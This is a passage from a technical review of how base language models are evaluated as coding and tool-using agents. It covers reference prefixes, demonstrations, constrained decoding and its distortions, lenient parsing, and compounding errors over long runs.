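There is less evidence on competence. Verma and colleagues inserted two failed actions into each example and expected the examples to guide the models less well. Instead, GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 50% and both GPT-3.5 models improved, while Claude lost about 3 points. The failures may have helped because the examples also showed how to continue after one. For a base model, the natural test would compare demonstrations by a weak and a strong agent on the same tasks, in the same format and of equal length.

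### What a reference prefix adds

To build their prefixes, Qin and colleagues collected runs by three post-trained models: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. For each task in SWE-bench Verified they picked one run at random and kept its first three steps. Every base model received the same prefix for a given task. They then varied the length of the prefix on 100 tasks, with three runs per task:

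| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 41% | 28.00% | 46% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 43% | 32.00% | 53% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

The top row may be the most important. Without any prefix, both models solved about a quarter of the tasks, roughly 70% of what they solved with a three-step prefix. The older LLaMA-30B needed examples to get any house search right. The newer models probably needed less help because pretraining data now includes agent runs. The result also counts against Yu and colleagues' claim that the end-to-end pass@k of base models on coding tasks is typically zero, even for very large k.

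Qin and colleagues compare the prefix to the examples that evaluators have long given base models. They say it helps the model enter the expected pattern of interaction, but acknowledge that it also provides "lightweight task navigation". The prefix may reveal the repository's layout or open files that turn out to matter.

A three-step prefix for `slugify` might search for the function, print `slug.py`, and reproduce the double hyphen. The model would then start with the right file in its context and the bug confirmed. This saves very little work in a package with one small file, but it can save more in a repository with thousands, where finding the right file can be a large part of the job.

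The pattern of gains suggests that some came from this kind of help. The first step already contains a thought, a command and an observation, so it should bring most of the benefit if the prefix mainly teaches the format. It brought only 3.67 of Qwen's 9 points and 4 of MiMo's 14. The rest came with the second and third steps, by which time the reference agent had probably begun to open files. This is weak evidence, because each score is uncertain by several points and repeating a format may itself make the model follow it more reliably.

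MiMo also gained more from the prefix than Qwen did. It led Qwen by 4 points without a prefix and by 9 points with a three-step prefix. Qin and colleagues correctly stress that MiMo stayed ahead, but the size of its lead depended on the prefix. They also found that MiMo tends to keep exploring without ever making an edit. A prefix that includes the steps for finding the file might therefore help MiMo more than Qwen.

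A second set of prefixes, written by GLM-5.3-Flash for the same 100 tasks, changed no score by more than 3 points. For example, MiMo's pass@1 rose from 42.00% to 44.33%, while its pass@3 fell from 59% to 56%. The results therefore don't depend on one lucky set of runs, but both sets of prefixes could have helped with the tasks themselves, because a second capable agent would probably open many of the same files as the first.

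### When the prefix contains the answer

Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes began to reveal parts of the official fix. This is hard to avoid, since a strong agent may start editing on its fourth or fifth step, and a prefix that includes those edits is a partial solution. The researchers checked that the three-step prefixes neither contained nor directly revealed the fix.

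A check for leaked answers has to cover the thoughts as well as the commands. Suppose the third thought in the `slugify` prefix reads, "Each space is replaced separately, so the pattern should match a run of spaces." A program that searched the prefix for lines of the official patch would find nothing, even though the thought would have told the model what causes the bug and how to fix it. A stricter harness could delete the reference agent's thoughts, but then the model would see no example of one. Alternatively, a person could read a sample of the thoughts.

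Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA deliberately went much further by starting each test just before the decisive edit, so the base model gets the file, the diagnosis and any earlier edits. Their score is useful for measuring whether the model can write the fix once someone else has investigated, but it doesn't measure whether the model can solve the whole issue.

Examples can give similar help with single calls. For the weather tool, Xu and colleagues tried hand-picked examples with the same goal as the test case but different argument values. This improved success rates by up to 45%. They did not propose it as a practical method, because whoever chooses the example has to know the right answer.

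### A control for help with the task

An experiment could separate the two kinds of help by supplying each of them alone:

| | Location withheld | Location supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No example of the format | The task statement | The task statement and the names of the files that the reference agent opened |
| Example of the format | Three steps from a run on another repository | Three steps from a run on the same task |

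The difference between the two rows would estimate how much the model gains from seeing the format, and the difference between the two columns would estimate how much it gains from knowing where to look. If three steps from an unrelated repository also raised Qwen's score from 24% to about 33%, the prefix would be a fair way to introduce the format. If the score stayed near 24%, most of the original gain would have come from help with the task.

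The examples should be about the same length. A demonstration that stops after three steps might lead the model to abandon its own task early, so the experiment should also include a complete run on another repository. 100 tasks are too few to split a 9-point gain with any confidence, and using all 500 would cut the standard errors by more than half.

Without new runs, the evaluator could divide the 100 tasks by whether the prefix had opened a file that the official fix changes, and compare each group's gain over the runs without a prefix. A gain only on tasks where the prefix had opened such a file would suggest that the prefix helped with the task itself.

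Whatever the result, demonstrations have a practical advantage over reference prefixes, because one good demonstration can work for a whole benchmark, while a reference prefix requires another agent to have attempted each task first.

### Length and choice of examples

A demonstration of d tokens adds about n × d tokens of processing to a run of n steps, unless the server stores its earlier computations. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each extra demonstration added on the order of 100,000 tokens per task. At about 13 steps per task, that implies a demonstration of roughly 8,000 tokens.

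An early checkpoint may not have room for a demonstration this long. The Tencent model trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens during its first two stages, so one demonstration would fill the whole length. Reference prefixes are much shorter. Qin and colleagues cut every observation in the prefix to 3,000 characters, which limits the observations from three steps to perhaps 3,000 tokens.

The choice of demonstration matters at least as much as its length. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o, a post-trained model, and built a pool of about 140 solved tasks by letting it retry until a checker accepted the result. The model solved 35.1% of test tasks without a demonstration and 50.6% with a fixed, tidy example written by hand. Its own runs were better examples, despite their detours. A random run from the pool raised the success rate to 58.9%, the run on the most similar task raised it to 64.0%,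 and two runs chosen to complement each other raised it to 65.8%.

Choosing demonstrations by similarity can again give away most of a solution, because the closest task in the pool may need nearly the same calls in the same order. Gupta and colleagues also tested tasks involving apps absent from the pool. The selected demonstrations still helped there, but the best result was only 38.7%, compared with 33.6% for the fixed example.

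They also tried short excerpts instead of more full runs. At each step, the harness searched the pool for thoughts similar to the model's latest one and added up to two matching excerpts to the end of the prompt, for that step only. This generally helped and added very little overhead. The method may suit base models less well, because they could carry on with the excerpt's task, much as they did with the plans the NVIDIA team inserted.

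### Examples in place of instruction tuning

If a few examples can teach a format, more of them might replace instruction tuning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) proposed URIAL, a prompt that combines system instructions with three fixed examples of questions and answers. The answers were rewritten in a style people prefer, because readers often disliked a base model's ordinary answers even when the facts were right. With this prompt, a base model can act as a chat assistant without tuning.

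*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared several base models prompted with URIAL against their tuned versions on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and also tried using far more examples. Three examples drawn at random from a carefully curated instruction dataset worked about as well as URIAL's, or better, so the hand-made style was not essential. But conversation doesn't require valid commands or involve results from a computer, so neither this paper nor the URIAL work settles the question for agents.

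Xu and colleagues come closer, because they compared examples with tuning on the same base model. These are the success rates of LLaMA-30B on four of their tools:

| Tool | Documentation only | Three examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 39% | 78% | 100% |
| House search | 0% | 66% | 85% |
| Trip booking | 0% | 45% | 87.5% |
| Google Sheets | 0% | 37.1% | 4.3% |

Tuning clearly did better than prompting on the first three tools, each of which had 1,800 template-generated examples in the tuning data. On Google Sheets, with only 118 tuning examples, putting three examples in the prompt worked far better than tuning. An evaluator who tunes a checkpoint on too little suitable data can therefore underestimate its abilities more than one who writes a good prompt.

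Adding examples has not always helped. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues saw no improvement beyond six demonstrations. They expected complex tasks to need more, but the input limits of the time left little room. Limits are now much higher, yet fifty demonstrations of the length used on AppWorld would still take about 400,000 tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted with two well-chosen demonstrations, solved 65.8% of tasks and beat most of the trained agents they compared it with. The best trained agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, solved 71.3%. Since the prompted and trained agents used different models, the comparison can't show how much of the gain from training a model could be had by prompting it instead. To measure this, an evaluator would have to run one base model with an increasing number of complete demonstrations from other repositories, then tune it on those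 same demonstrations and test it again.

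## Can constrained decoding stand in for format training?

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format at each step of generation, so it can rule out malformed calls, while demonstrations only make them less likely. The constraint applies up to the call's closing bracket, whereas a prefill controls only the first characters. The method leaves the weights unchanged and works on both base and tuned models. It needs the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that commercial services often withhold these, but an evaluator who has a checkpoint's weights can compute them.

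### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a harness accepts only a JSON object with one key, `command`, whose value is a string. A constrained-decoding engine compiles this schema into a finite automaton, a set of states plus a rule for which state follows each character. One state might mean "the key is half written" and another "inside the string". *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to a complete valid output, and dead if none does. The engine allows a token if its characters, read in order, lead from the current state to a live one.

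Each step of generation then goes as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. This is the mask.
3. The engine divides the remaining probabilities by their sum Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. The sampler draws a token, and the automaton moves to the next state.

In symbols, an allowed token v gets the probability

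q(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Z,

and every other token gets zero.

In the `slugify` example, the model wrote `{"tool": "bash", "cmd": "cat slug.py"`. After `{"`, it might give `tool` a probability of 0.60, `cmd` 0.25, `command` 0.10, and shorter pieces such as `com` 0.02 in total (the numbers are invented). Only `command` and the shorter pieces can still lead to a valid call, so their total probability Z is 0.12, and the probability of `command` rises to 0.83. If the sampler draws `com`, the constraint forces the rest of the word in the following steps.

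The automaton also detects where a JSON call ends, which is hard to do with a stop sequence. It tracks whether a brace is inside a string, so the engine can end generation at the brace that closes the call.

Schemas that allow objects to nest to any depth need more than a finite automaton, because the decoder has to count the open brackets. A pushdown automaton does this with a stack.

### Tokens and grammar symbols

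A JSON grammar uses symbols such as a quotation mark, a colon or a number, which do not match a language model's tokens one to one. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a brace and a line break, while a long number may take several tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building constrained decoding engines. Before the model samples each token, the engine has to check every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, whereas an ordinary parser checks one finished text.

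The mismatch can also lower accuracy. An engine that only accepts tokens that line up with the grammar's symbols would forbid the combined token and force the model to write the quotation mark and brace separately. That split is rare in the model's training data, and a badly placed prefill causes the same problem. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that the drop in accuracy can be significant, and proposed an engine that interferes with the model's usual tokens as little as possible.

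Outlines, an early and widely used engine, avoids checking the whole vocabulary at every step by building an index in advance that lists the allowed tokens for each state. Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described this method in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023). *XGrammar* (2024) extended the idea to pushdown automata. The top of the stack is enough to determine whether most tokens are allowed, so the engine decides those beforehand and checks only the few remaining tokens during generation.

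Agents create a further problem because each request may offer different tools and so need a new grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that reuses the parts grammars have in common and computes many masks only when generation reaches them. The engine prepared a grammar for function calls in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than a second. On roughly 11,000 schemas from another benchmark, it took an average of 126 microseconds per mask, which adds about 1% to the roughly 10 milliseconds Llama-3.1-8B took to produce a token in the same paper. In full function-calling tests, constrained runs took at most 6% longer than unconstrained ones.

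*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which compares constrained decoding engines on speed, coverage and quality, reports that constraints can make generation up to 50% faster. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a key, an engine can insert it without running the model.

Speed is therefore no longer a reason to avoid constraints, but software faults may be. When Li and colleagues ran a rival engine, llguidance, in the same server, Qwen3-0.6B returned empty outputs and Llama-3.1-8B drifted from English into other languages. An evaluator who saw only the scores could mistake either fault for a weakness of the model.

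### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask removes tokens that have no valid continuation and keeps the rest, however unlikely their valid continuations are. Suppose the grammar allows two tokens, `a` and `b`, and the model assigns `a` a probability of 0.9. If the model continued freely after `a`, only 1% of the results would be valid, compared with 90% after `b`.

| | Token a | Token b |
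|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of continuations that are valid | 1% | 90% |
| Probability of the token and a valid continuation | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Chosen under masking | 90% | 10% |
| Chosen when conditioning on validity | 9% | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask allows both and the sampler picks `a` 90% of the time. Conditioning on validity would instead keep the model's relative probabilities among complete valid outputs. Valid outputs with `a` have a total probability of 0.009 and those with `b` have 0.09, so the sampler would pick `b` 91% of the time (0.09 / (0.009 + 0.09)).

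Suppose a base model is choosing the token after `{"command": "`. Token a might be `This`, which would normally open a paragraph of prose with line breaks that a JSON string forbids. Token b might be `cat`. Under masking, the model usually starts the paragraph and the engine blocks the line breaks to keep it inside the string, so the harness runs a sentence as a shell command.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example of how masking can distort a model's output distribution. A model produces random strings of five binary digits, and a grammar allows a string that starts with 0 only if the other digits are also 0. There are 17 valid strings, so `00000` should appear once in 17 draws on average. Under masking it appears in half of them, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the engine then forces the rest to be 0.

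Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to say the opposite: with the same prompt, the same required format and the same preceding reasoning, masking never makes the correct answer less likely. If Y is the correct answer and the grammar allows it, its probability under masking is

q(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. No Z exceeds one, so q(Y) is at least p(Y).

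Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking is better than letting the model fail, but it can still be far worse than conditioning the same probabilities on validity. Suppose that in the table every valid continuation of b is a correct call and no continuation of a is. A single unconstrained attempt is then correct 9% of the time. Masking raises this to 10%, while conditioning on validity would raise it to 91%.

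### Conditioning on validity

Researchers call the attempt to sample from the conditional distribution grammar-aligned decoding. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, Park and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with a quantity named expected future grammaticality. This is the probability c that the model, continuing freely from the text so far, will end with a valid output. The right probability for the next token is then

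p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, valid) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × c(x₁, …, xₜ) / c(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

For token b, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099, or 91%. The mask replaces c, the chance of a valid ending, with a yes or no, so it treats a 1% chance the same as a 90% chance.

Computing c is difficult because it depends on every possible continuation. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with overestimates and lowers them whenever a sample reveals an invalid branch, but it can take thousands of samples for the estimates to start to converge. An agent would have to restart the estimation at every step, because c depends on the whole transcript, which changes with each observation.

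A much simpler method, rejection sampling, is often good enough for an agent. The harness lets the model write without a mask, discards the turn if the parser rejects it, and samples again. The accepted turns follow the conditional distribution exactly. The average number of attempts is one divided by the share of valid outputs, or about ten in the table. With a prefill, half of the NVIDIA team's generations contained a readable action, so the average would be two attempts per turn if that share held for every prompt. In practice some prompts will need many more, so the evaluator should set and publish a limit. Resampling an unreadable turn reveals nothing about the task, such as whether a patch passes the tests.

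Another remedy is to make valid outputs likely before applying any constraint. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to valid continuations. If the transcript already shows the format, that probability is high at most steps and the mask has little to correct. Low probability on valid continuations may also explain why runs with a grammar but no mention of the format in the prompt produced incoherent output in *The Format Tax*, which left them out for that reason. A grammar works best when added to the transcript formats and demonstrations described above.

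### Better tool calls

*Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested ToolDec, which constrains decoding with an automaton built from a tool's documentation. On a benchmark of web tools, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, made syntax errors in more than 90% of tasks and completed none. With ToolDec, it made no syntax errors and reached an answer in 26% to 50.5% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks and the search method. Without ToolDec, ToolLLM, a model fine-tuned on data in the benchmark's own format, still made syntax errors in 21% to 49% of tasks.

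The experiment probably included one base model, LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues describe it as "instruction-tuned" in one place and "pre-trained" in another, but Meta released the original LLaMA only as a base model. With constrained decoding, its accuracy on 68 maths problems that required calls to arithmetic functions rose from 6% to 13.2%, or from four problems to nine. It had previously made syntax errors on 19 problems, so most of these still ended in a wrong answer after the errors were removed. On another test, which required choosing among up to 234 tools but not filling in arguments, its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 42.4%. This suggests that LLaMA could often identify roughly the right tool but could not produce its exact name.

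Li and colleagues measured how many calls were valid and how many were correct on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. They label only one of their Llama models as instruction-tuned, but the others probably are too.

| Model | Valid, no constraint | Correct, no constraint | Correct, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.07% | 6.07% | 32.84% |
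| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.70% | 33.12% | 77.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.95% | 59.48% | 80.93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.94% | 45.60% | 86.41% |

With the constraint, every call was valid. Dividing the gain in correct calls by the gain in valid calls gives a rough success rate for the calls that the constraint made valid. For the 70B model this rate is 85%, compared with 88% for the calls that were valid without the constraint. The figures are 75% and 81% for the 3B model, and 65% and 89% for the 8B model. Most of the calls that the constraint made valid were therefore correct in these three models, but only about a third of all the 1B model's calls were correct under the constraint.

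Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a similar limit in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Constraints raised the share of outputs that fit the schema to 100%, up from a range of 78.6% to 92.9%. They fixed every type error, such as a number written as text, but errors in multi-step function calling remained. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the remaining failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

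Constrained decoding sometimes helps only a little, as with LLaMA on the weather tool, where most errors were wrong functions or wrong arguments. A grammar can prevent calls to nonexistent functions, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right one from those that exist.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict formats make models reason worse. The study compared free text with several kinds of structured output on maths problems and small puzzles, using tuned models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The strictest format, a commercial setting called JSON mode, usually did worst on these tasks, though it did best on some classification tasks.

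One of the failures was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. Every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer without working anything out first. A schema that fixed the order of the two fields would have prevented this.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of the company that makes Outlines, which has an interest in the outcome. He pointed out that one of the prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. With proper, matching prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% vs. 77%, 77% vs. 73%, and 44% vs. 41%). The 4-point lead on the letter puzzle amounts to six of 150 questions and could be chance. The results are good evidence that constrained decoding doesn't greatly reduce accuracy,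 but only weak evidence that it improves it.

Castillo (2024) repeated the test in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* and reached the same conclusion about Llama. But with three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, also a tuned model, solved 92.68% of the object-tracking puzzles in free text and only 65.85% under a strict schema. Without examples, the gap was about 5 points. These comparisons changed both the requested format and the decoding, so it is unclear which caused the loss.

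*The Format Tax* measured the two causes of accuracy loss separately in six open models, all tuned. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that masking maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt stayed the same. Most of their models, and probably all, are tuned.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the two papers score an answer in the wrong format. Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong even if the content is right, so a mask raises the score when it makes a correct answer readable. *The Format Tax* tries to extract the answer anyway, so a mask adds little and any harm to the reasoning is visible in the score. For an agent, the stricter scoring is closer to practice if the harness rejects malformed calls, and the more lenient scoring is closer if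 it can interpret them.

The largest gains in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, up to 17.4%, came from constraints on the content. In the letter puzzle, for example, the answer had to consist of exactly four letters, which gave the model some information about the answer. A grammar could do the same in a coding test by allowing only the names of real files, so that the model no longer had to remember or look up the paths. Allowing only the files that the official fix changes would give away a large part of the solution.

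None of these studies shows how a strict format affects a base model's reasoning. Requesting a format in the prompt may not harm a base model as it does a tuned one, because a base model continues the text so far rather than following a request. But a base model probably still needs room to reason before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a tuned model forced to call a function goes straight to the arguments without reasoning first. On hard maths problems, its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328.

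### Where the constraint should begin

An agent can still reason freely if the grammar constrains only its commands. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model write without constraints until a trigger token appears, then applies the grammar. XGrammar-2 does the same with tags, so a harness could turn on a grammar only when the model writes `<bash>` or the name of a tool.

But a base model may never write the trigger. XGrammar-2's 100% validity applies only when the model makes a call, and in the NVIDIA tests nearly half of one checkpoint's generations were prose without a call. In the setup Nguyen and colleagues used, the constraint starts when the model tries to end its output or after 600 tokens of free text, whichever comes first. A harness for a base model could avoid the problem the same way, though this would sometimes cut a thought off mid-sentence.

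The alternative is to generate a draft in one call and the constrained output in another. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports that this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's rate of correct answers in valid JSON from 15.24% to 39.0% on maths problems. The evidence for base agents is less encouraging, since separately written plans made actions less readable in the NVIDIA tests. A grammar would make the actions readable again, but the model might still put more of the plan into the command.

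### Scoring a fixed list of actions

An older method has the model score a fixed list of actions instead of writing one. SayCan, a robot system Google presented in 2022, chose from skills such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". At each step, a language model scored every skill by how probable its description was as the next piece of text, and a second learned model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current state. The system multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, added its description to the text and repeated. The main version used the base model PaLM, which needed no format training because it never had to generate text.

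For an action a made of tokens a₁ to a_m, the language model's score is

p(a | h) = p(a₁ | h) × p(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × p(a_m | h, a₁, …, a_m₋₁),

where h is the record so far. Dividing each action's score by the sum over the whole list gives the model's distribution conditioned on the list, without the distortion described above. With a few hundred actions this is easy to compute. Long descriptions tend to score lower because they multiply more numbers below one, so evaluators sometimes correct for length. Each action also needs an end marker. Otherwise `open` would always score at least as high as `open_file`, which begins with the same letters.

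ToolDec does something similar for tool names. It arranges them in a tree by their tokens, and a mask keeps the model on a branch. This takes less computation than scoring every name, but it brings back the distortion, because the model picks the first token of a name before the later tokens can affect the choice. A careful evaluator could score the full tool names and then let the model write the arguments under a grammar.

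Restricting the model to a list of valid actions does not suit most coding agents, because a shell has no fixed list of commands. The restriction also helps the model by showing which actions are possible. In a text game with twenty legal moves, even a random choice is right fairly often, so an evaluator should publish the random-choice baseline with the model's score.

### Reading more spellings of a call

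Lenient parsing leaves the model's output alone and changes the program that reads it, which can raise measured accuracy considerably. Kurt ran three parsers on the same recorded answers to the letter puzzle from the experiment by Tam and colleagues. A strict pattern found the correct answer in 35% of cases. A second language model, which Tam and colleagues had used as their parser, found it in 57%, and a few extra patterns for answers such as "e-S-S-E" brought the figure to 61%.

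Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report a more extreme case on BFCL in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. Phi-4-mini scored zero on every category that required a call, because the official parser found no call in any of its answers. Most answers were explanations with the call written as Python code, and others had missing or doubled tags. When the researchers also accepted these formats, the model scored 24.7% on the questions written by the benchmark's creators and 39.2% on those contributed by users.

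This result comes from one model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Kovalenko and Redchych call it a "base model" because they had not yet fine-tuned it themselves. A true base model might write calls in even more ways, or write none at all, so these figures can't be used to estimate how one would perform.

Under the official parser, the fine-tuned version reached 74.5% and 63.8% on the two groups of questions. Lenient parsing alone would therefore have delivered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning on the first group and about 60% on the second. The rest required the model to behave differently. Even under lenient parsing, the untuned version wrote a call in only 60% to 68% of the cases that needed one, and it often wrote a single call when the question required several.

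A parser and a grammar can treat the same mistake very differently. Suppose a base model writes the `slugify` repair in JSON and forgets to escape the quotation marks:

```
{"command": "sed -i 's/"\\s"/"\\s+"/' slug.py"}
```

A strict parser rejects this. A lenient one could take everything between the opening `"command": "` and the final `"}`, which is exactly the right command. Under a grammar, however, the first unescaped quotation mark ends the string, and the engine then allows little except a closing brace:

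```
{"command": "sed -i 's/"}
```

This is valid JSON, but the shell reports an unfinished quotation. In making the JSON valid, the constraint broke a command that had been correct. The evaluator's count of format errors also falls to zero, so the failure looks like a lack of skill. The harness could log Z at each step to keep the format problem visible. A very small Z means that the model would have broken the format without the mask.

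A lenient parser can extract a call the model did not make, such as `rm slug.py` from the sentence "do not run `rm slug.py`". Evaluators should therefore decide which spellings to accept before they see the scores, and check a sample of the extracted calls by hand.

### The right call and the right moment to stop

Constrained decoding guarantees only that a completed call will fit the schema, with an existing tool and arguments of the right type. A JSON string can be any length, so a base model that keeps writing inside one can reach the token limit before it closes the call, leaving the harness with an incomplete object. Setting a maximum string length prevents this but may cut off a long edit.

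A grammar also cannot determine whether a call is needed. BFCL includes questions for which none of the offered functions is suitable and the right response is to make no call. Phi-4-mini scored 100% on these under the official parser, but only because the parser could not read any of its calls. Under the lenient parser, it scored 87.5%. A grammar that required a call every time would score 0%. A grammar that allowed either a call or plain text would leave the choice to the model, and a base model tends to continue in prose.

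An automaton can end a command at the right bracket, but it also can't determine when the task is finished, because that depends on the state of the repository. If the grammar includes `submit` as a tool, the model can always format the call correctly, but it may still submit too early or never. Qwen's base model explicitly submitted in only about a fifth of its runs, although the Tencent harness already gave it a simple tag for doing so. A harness could block `submit` until the model has changed a source file and run the tests, or grade whatever is in the repository after the last permitted step. Either rule would probably raise the score of a base model that can write the patch, but the harness would then make part of the decision the test was supposed to measure.

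## Why do base models fail over many steps even when the format holds?

Even rare format errors are likely to end a run if it is long enough. If errors are independent and one unreadable turn ends the run, a model's chance of getting through n turns is pⁿ, where p is the share of its turns that are readable. For the Tencent model, p rose from 88.81% after the first training stage to 99.41% after the second, which would raise its chance of getting through 30 turns from about 3% to about 84%.

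Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, H is about 6 turns for the first checkpoint and 117 for the second. An increase of less than 11 percentage points in the per-turn success rate makes the feasible run about 20 times as long.

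Real harnesses tolerate errors better. The Tencent tests capped runs at thirty turns, but a run can finish in fewer. Errors may also cluster in a few runs. If all of the first checkpoint's unreadable turns fell in one of nine runs, the other eight would be unaffected.

Many agent programs also retry unreadable turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a search of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops, describes a planner that keeps calling the model until the output parses. If errors were independent, a single retry per turn would reduce the first checkpoint's lost turns to 1.25% and raise its chance of getting through 30 turns from 3% to 69%. A readable but mistaken command usually does even less damage, since a search that finds nothing uses up only one step.

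Most of the second checkpoint's failures therefore came from what the model did in turns the harness could read. Even if every unreadable turn had ended its run, about 84% of runs would have survived, but only 36.33% produced a patch that could be applied, and 10.15% solved the task. Qin and colleagues report that readability stayed high in the third stage while the share of solved runs rose to 27.30%.

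### When one error leads to another

The formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the accuracy of the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave chat models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

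Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To test whether the length of the record or the errors in it caused this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Length hurt accuracy somewhat, because it was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The largest models mostly overcame the effect of length, but earlier errors still lowered their accuracy.

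Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training a model to predict the most likely continuation. A record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in tuned models, where earlier wrong answers in the context could lead a model to answer incorrectly, even on questions it had at first answered confidently.

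Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong. The cause could be their reinforcement learning or the harness, which removed the reasoning from earlier turns. A base model has had no reinforcement learning, so it should be at least as prone to self-conditioning as the chat models were, but this experiment did not include one.

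### Loops, early submissions and endless searching

In the Tencent tests, Qin and colleagues saw three failures that a readable format does not prevent. Some base models repeated the same action without making progress. Some submitted before editing a source file. Others, particularly MiMo-V2.5, kept searching and reading but never made an edit. The line Yu and colleagues added to their prompts to request an edit addresses this last failure.

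The Tencent harness gives the model one chance to recover from each of the first two failures:

- When the model first submits without an edit, the harness rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one source file should change. If the model does it again, the harness accepts an empty patch and ends the run.
- When the model first repeats an action in this way, the harness suppresses the repeat and adds a hint to try a different approach. If the model falls into the same pattern again, the run ends.

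The harness never supplies an edit or a command. The rule on submissions can only help a model, since an empty patch would fail anyway, but the rule on repeats can end a run that might have recovered. The published ablations vary the format and the prefix but not the hints, so it is unknown how much the hints help. A base model may also copy a hint or ignore it.

Neither rule catches a model that keeps searching endlessly. On the `slugify` bug, such a model might print `slug.py`, then the tests, then the change log, then every file that imports the function. Each command is new and sensible, so no hint appears, and the run reaches its thirtieth step without changing anything.

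Rules against repetition need to allow for commands that an agent repeats for good reason, such as running the tests after each edit. According to *DeLoop* (2026), the coding agent OpenHands counts a run as stuck only when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row.

### Qwen and MiMo on the same 100 tasks

Two base models with similar scores can fail in quite different ways. Qin and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task:

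| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| Empty patch | 24.3% | 33.7% |
| Patch that failed | 42.7% | 24.3% |
| Correct, as a share of non-empty patches | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Run ended because of repetition | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Failed patches that broke something else | 44 | 20 |
| Failed patches that left the product code unchanged | 19 | 5 |
| Median size of a failed patch | 16 lines | 11 lines |

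Qwen edited more readily than MiMo and was wrong more often. The researchers read its failed patches and found edits in the wrong layer of the code, partial fixes, and unnecessarily broad changes. MiMo's patches were smaller and more often right, but it produced no patch in a third of its runs.

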